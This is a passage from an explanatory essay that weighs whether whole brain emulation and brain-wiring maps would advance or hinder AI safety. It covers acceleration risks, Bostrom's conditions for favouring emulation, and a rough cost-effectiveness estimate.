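- **Leaving out the slow changes in cells that allow learning.** The copy might then behave like the person for half a minute but be unable to form new ideas, which would make it of little use for safety research.
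- **Keeping the whole project secret until it succeeds.** Secrecy would have to last for many years in a project with a large staff, and people who left would take their knowledge with them.

Another answer is that emulation researchers don't need to understand the brain's algorithms. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation. The foundation's founder, Randal Koene, raised the worry that emulation research might reveal the insights needed for superintelligent AI, but he and Anders Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily. Wiley explains that a project could concentrate on reproducing the low-level behaviour of nerve cells without working out what they compute together.

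Critics reply that anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex and train it, even without a theory. It's also doubtful that a project could succeed without much understanding of the brain. Simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor is enormously slower than running a program that does the same job, and a brain is far more complicated than a chip. A project would probably need to know which details it could leave out, which is close to knowing how the brain works.

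Emulation could come before AI if AI is hard to build or governments have halted it. In those cases, ideas from emulation research that help AI developers could do the most damage. Under a halt, emulation research could also become a legal way to make the progress that the halt was supposed to prevent. If AI arrives soon, these ideas may not matter much, because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, but then emulation won't come first either.

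### In defence of mapping the brain

The most persuasive reply defends only connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Its supporters can agree with the critics that a project to emulate a human being would probably do harm, but they think a wiring map would help AI safety more than it would help AI developers.

They expect the map to add little to AI because the cortex seems to use roughly the same learning method throughout. Researchers can study that method in a small piece of tissue, and have done so for decades. A map of the whole brain would show its state at one moment, which would reveal more about what the animal had learned than about how it learned.

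The areas that control innate drives, by contrast, contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of cells, with specialised jobs such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers describe only about ten groups a year in detail, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A full map could show which groups to study first, and might help to explain where compassion comes from. This could be useful to someone trying to give an AI good motives, but AI companies have less need of it if they only want more capable systems.

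Critics reply that drives may be impossible to understand apart from the rest of the mind, because a learning system can change what it values as it becomes more intelligent. They also distrust the argument that much better safety research justifies slightly faster AI. AI safety researchers have made this argument before about experiments with powerful AI systems, and the critics believe that work mostly accelerated AI. Even a well-intentioned funder may be unable to tell which projects would help safety more than they speed up AI.

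The underlying disagreement is about strategy. Someone who hopes to delay AI for as long as possible will see even a slight acceleration as seriously harmful, while someone who thinks AI will arrive regardless will accept it in return for progress on the control problem. The defenders have the stronger argument about wiring maps, because that dispute is about what a particular kind of data could reveal. But a programme to speed up emulation would need much more than a map, and the defenders' reply does little to support such a programme.

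### Advance warning

Bostrom notes that emulation would give more warning than AI. Someone might make an unexpected discovery in AI, but an emulation project would have to complete many laborious steps first. In 2014 he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away.

Advance warning makes emulation safer, but it may weaken the case for spending scarce money on it. If governments and companies can see a transition coming, more of them will prepare for it without encouragement. People who plan unusually far ahead might therefore do more good by working on the danger that others are likely to miss. This argument has become less clear now that AI attracts so much more attention than emulation. Some preparation also has to start early, because it might take decades to build institutions that could regulate emulations or to develop a theory of how to control AI, and nobody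 knows which a late start would harm more.

Bostrom also describes an argument, which he finds in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, for starting research on a dangerous technology early. On this argument, people will prepare seriously only when a large research programme convinces them that the technology is coming. A programme that starts early will progress slowly because the supporting tools are still primitive, giving society longer to prepare. Applied to emulation, this would be a reason to begin now. But Bostrom doesn't endorse such arguments, because they rely on steering other people's reactions instead of persuading them honestly, and he worries that they make it harder for people to trust one another. Starting early is also less attractive if AI developers can use the unfinished work throughout the extra years.

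### When promoting emulation makes most sense

On page 245, Bostrom writes that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who (1) is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI, (2) is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a world of several competing powers or the second transition, (3) expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time without a push, and (4) wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

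The last condition might apply to someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes, but fears that supporting AI directly would bring it too soon. Bostrom thinks the arrival dates are too uncertain to give this argument much weight. He adds that people who care mainly about those alive today have a separate reason to want faster progress towards emulation, because it could give the current generation a better chance of living to see superintelligence, and perhaps of living much longer. They might accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange, so their support for emulation research isn't evidence that it makes the world safer.

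The first and third conditions are hard to meet together. Emulation and AI can arrive close together only if AI comes late, and a long delay should also allow progress on the control problem. To meet both, a person has to remain very pessimistic about AI even after that delay. Such pessimism could be right, for example if human researchers can't solve the control problem however much time they have, but pessimism about the AI that companies are building now isn't enough.

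A positive expected effect also doesn't guarantee that a programme is good value. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a very simple estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would reduce existential risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. A small harm left out of the estimate could cancel that benefit. For example, if neuromorphic AI is ten percentage points riskier than de novo AI, as in the table, raising the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by three in 100,000 would cancel it.
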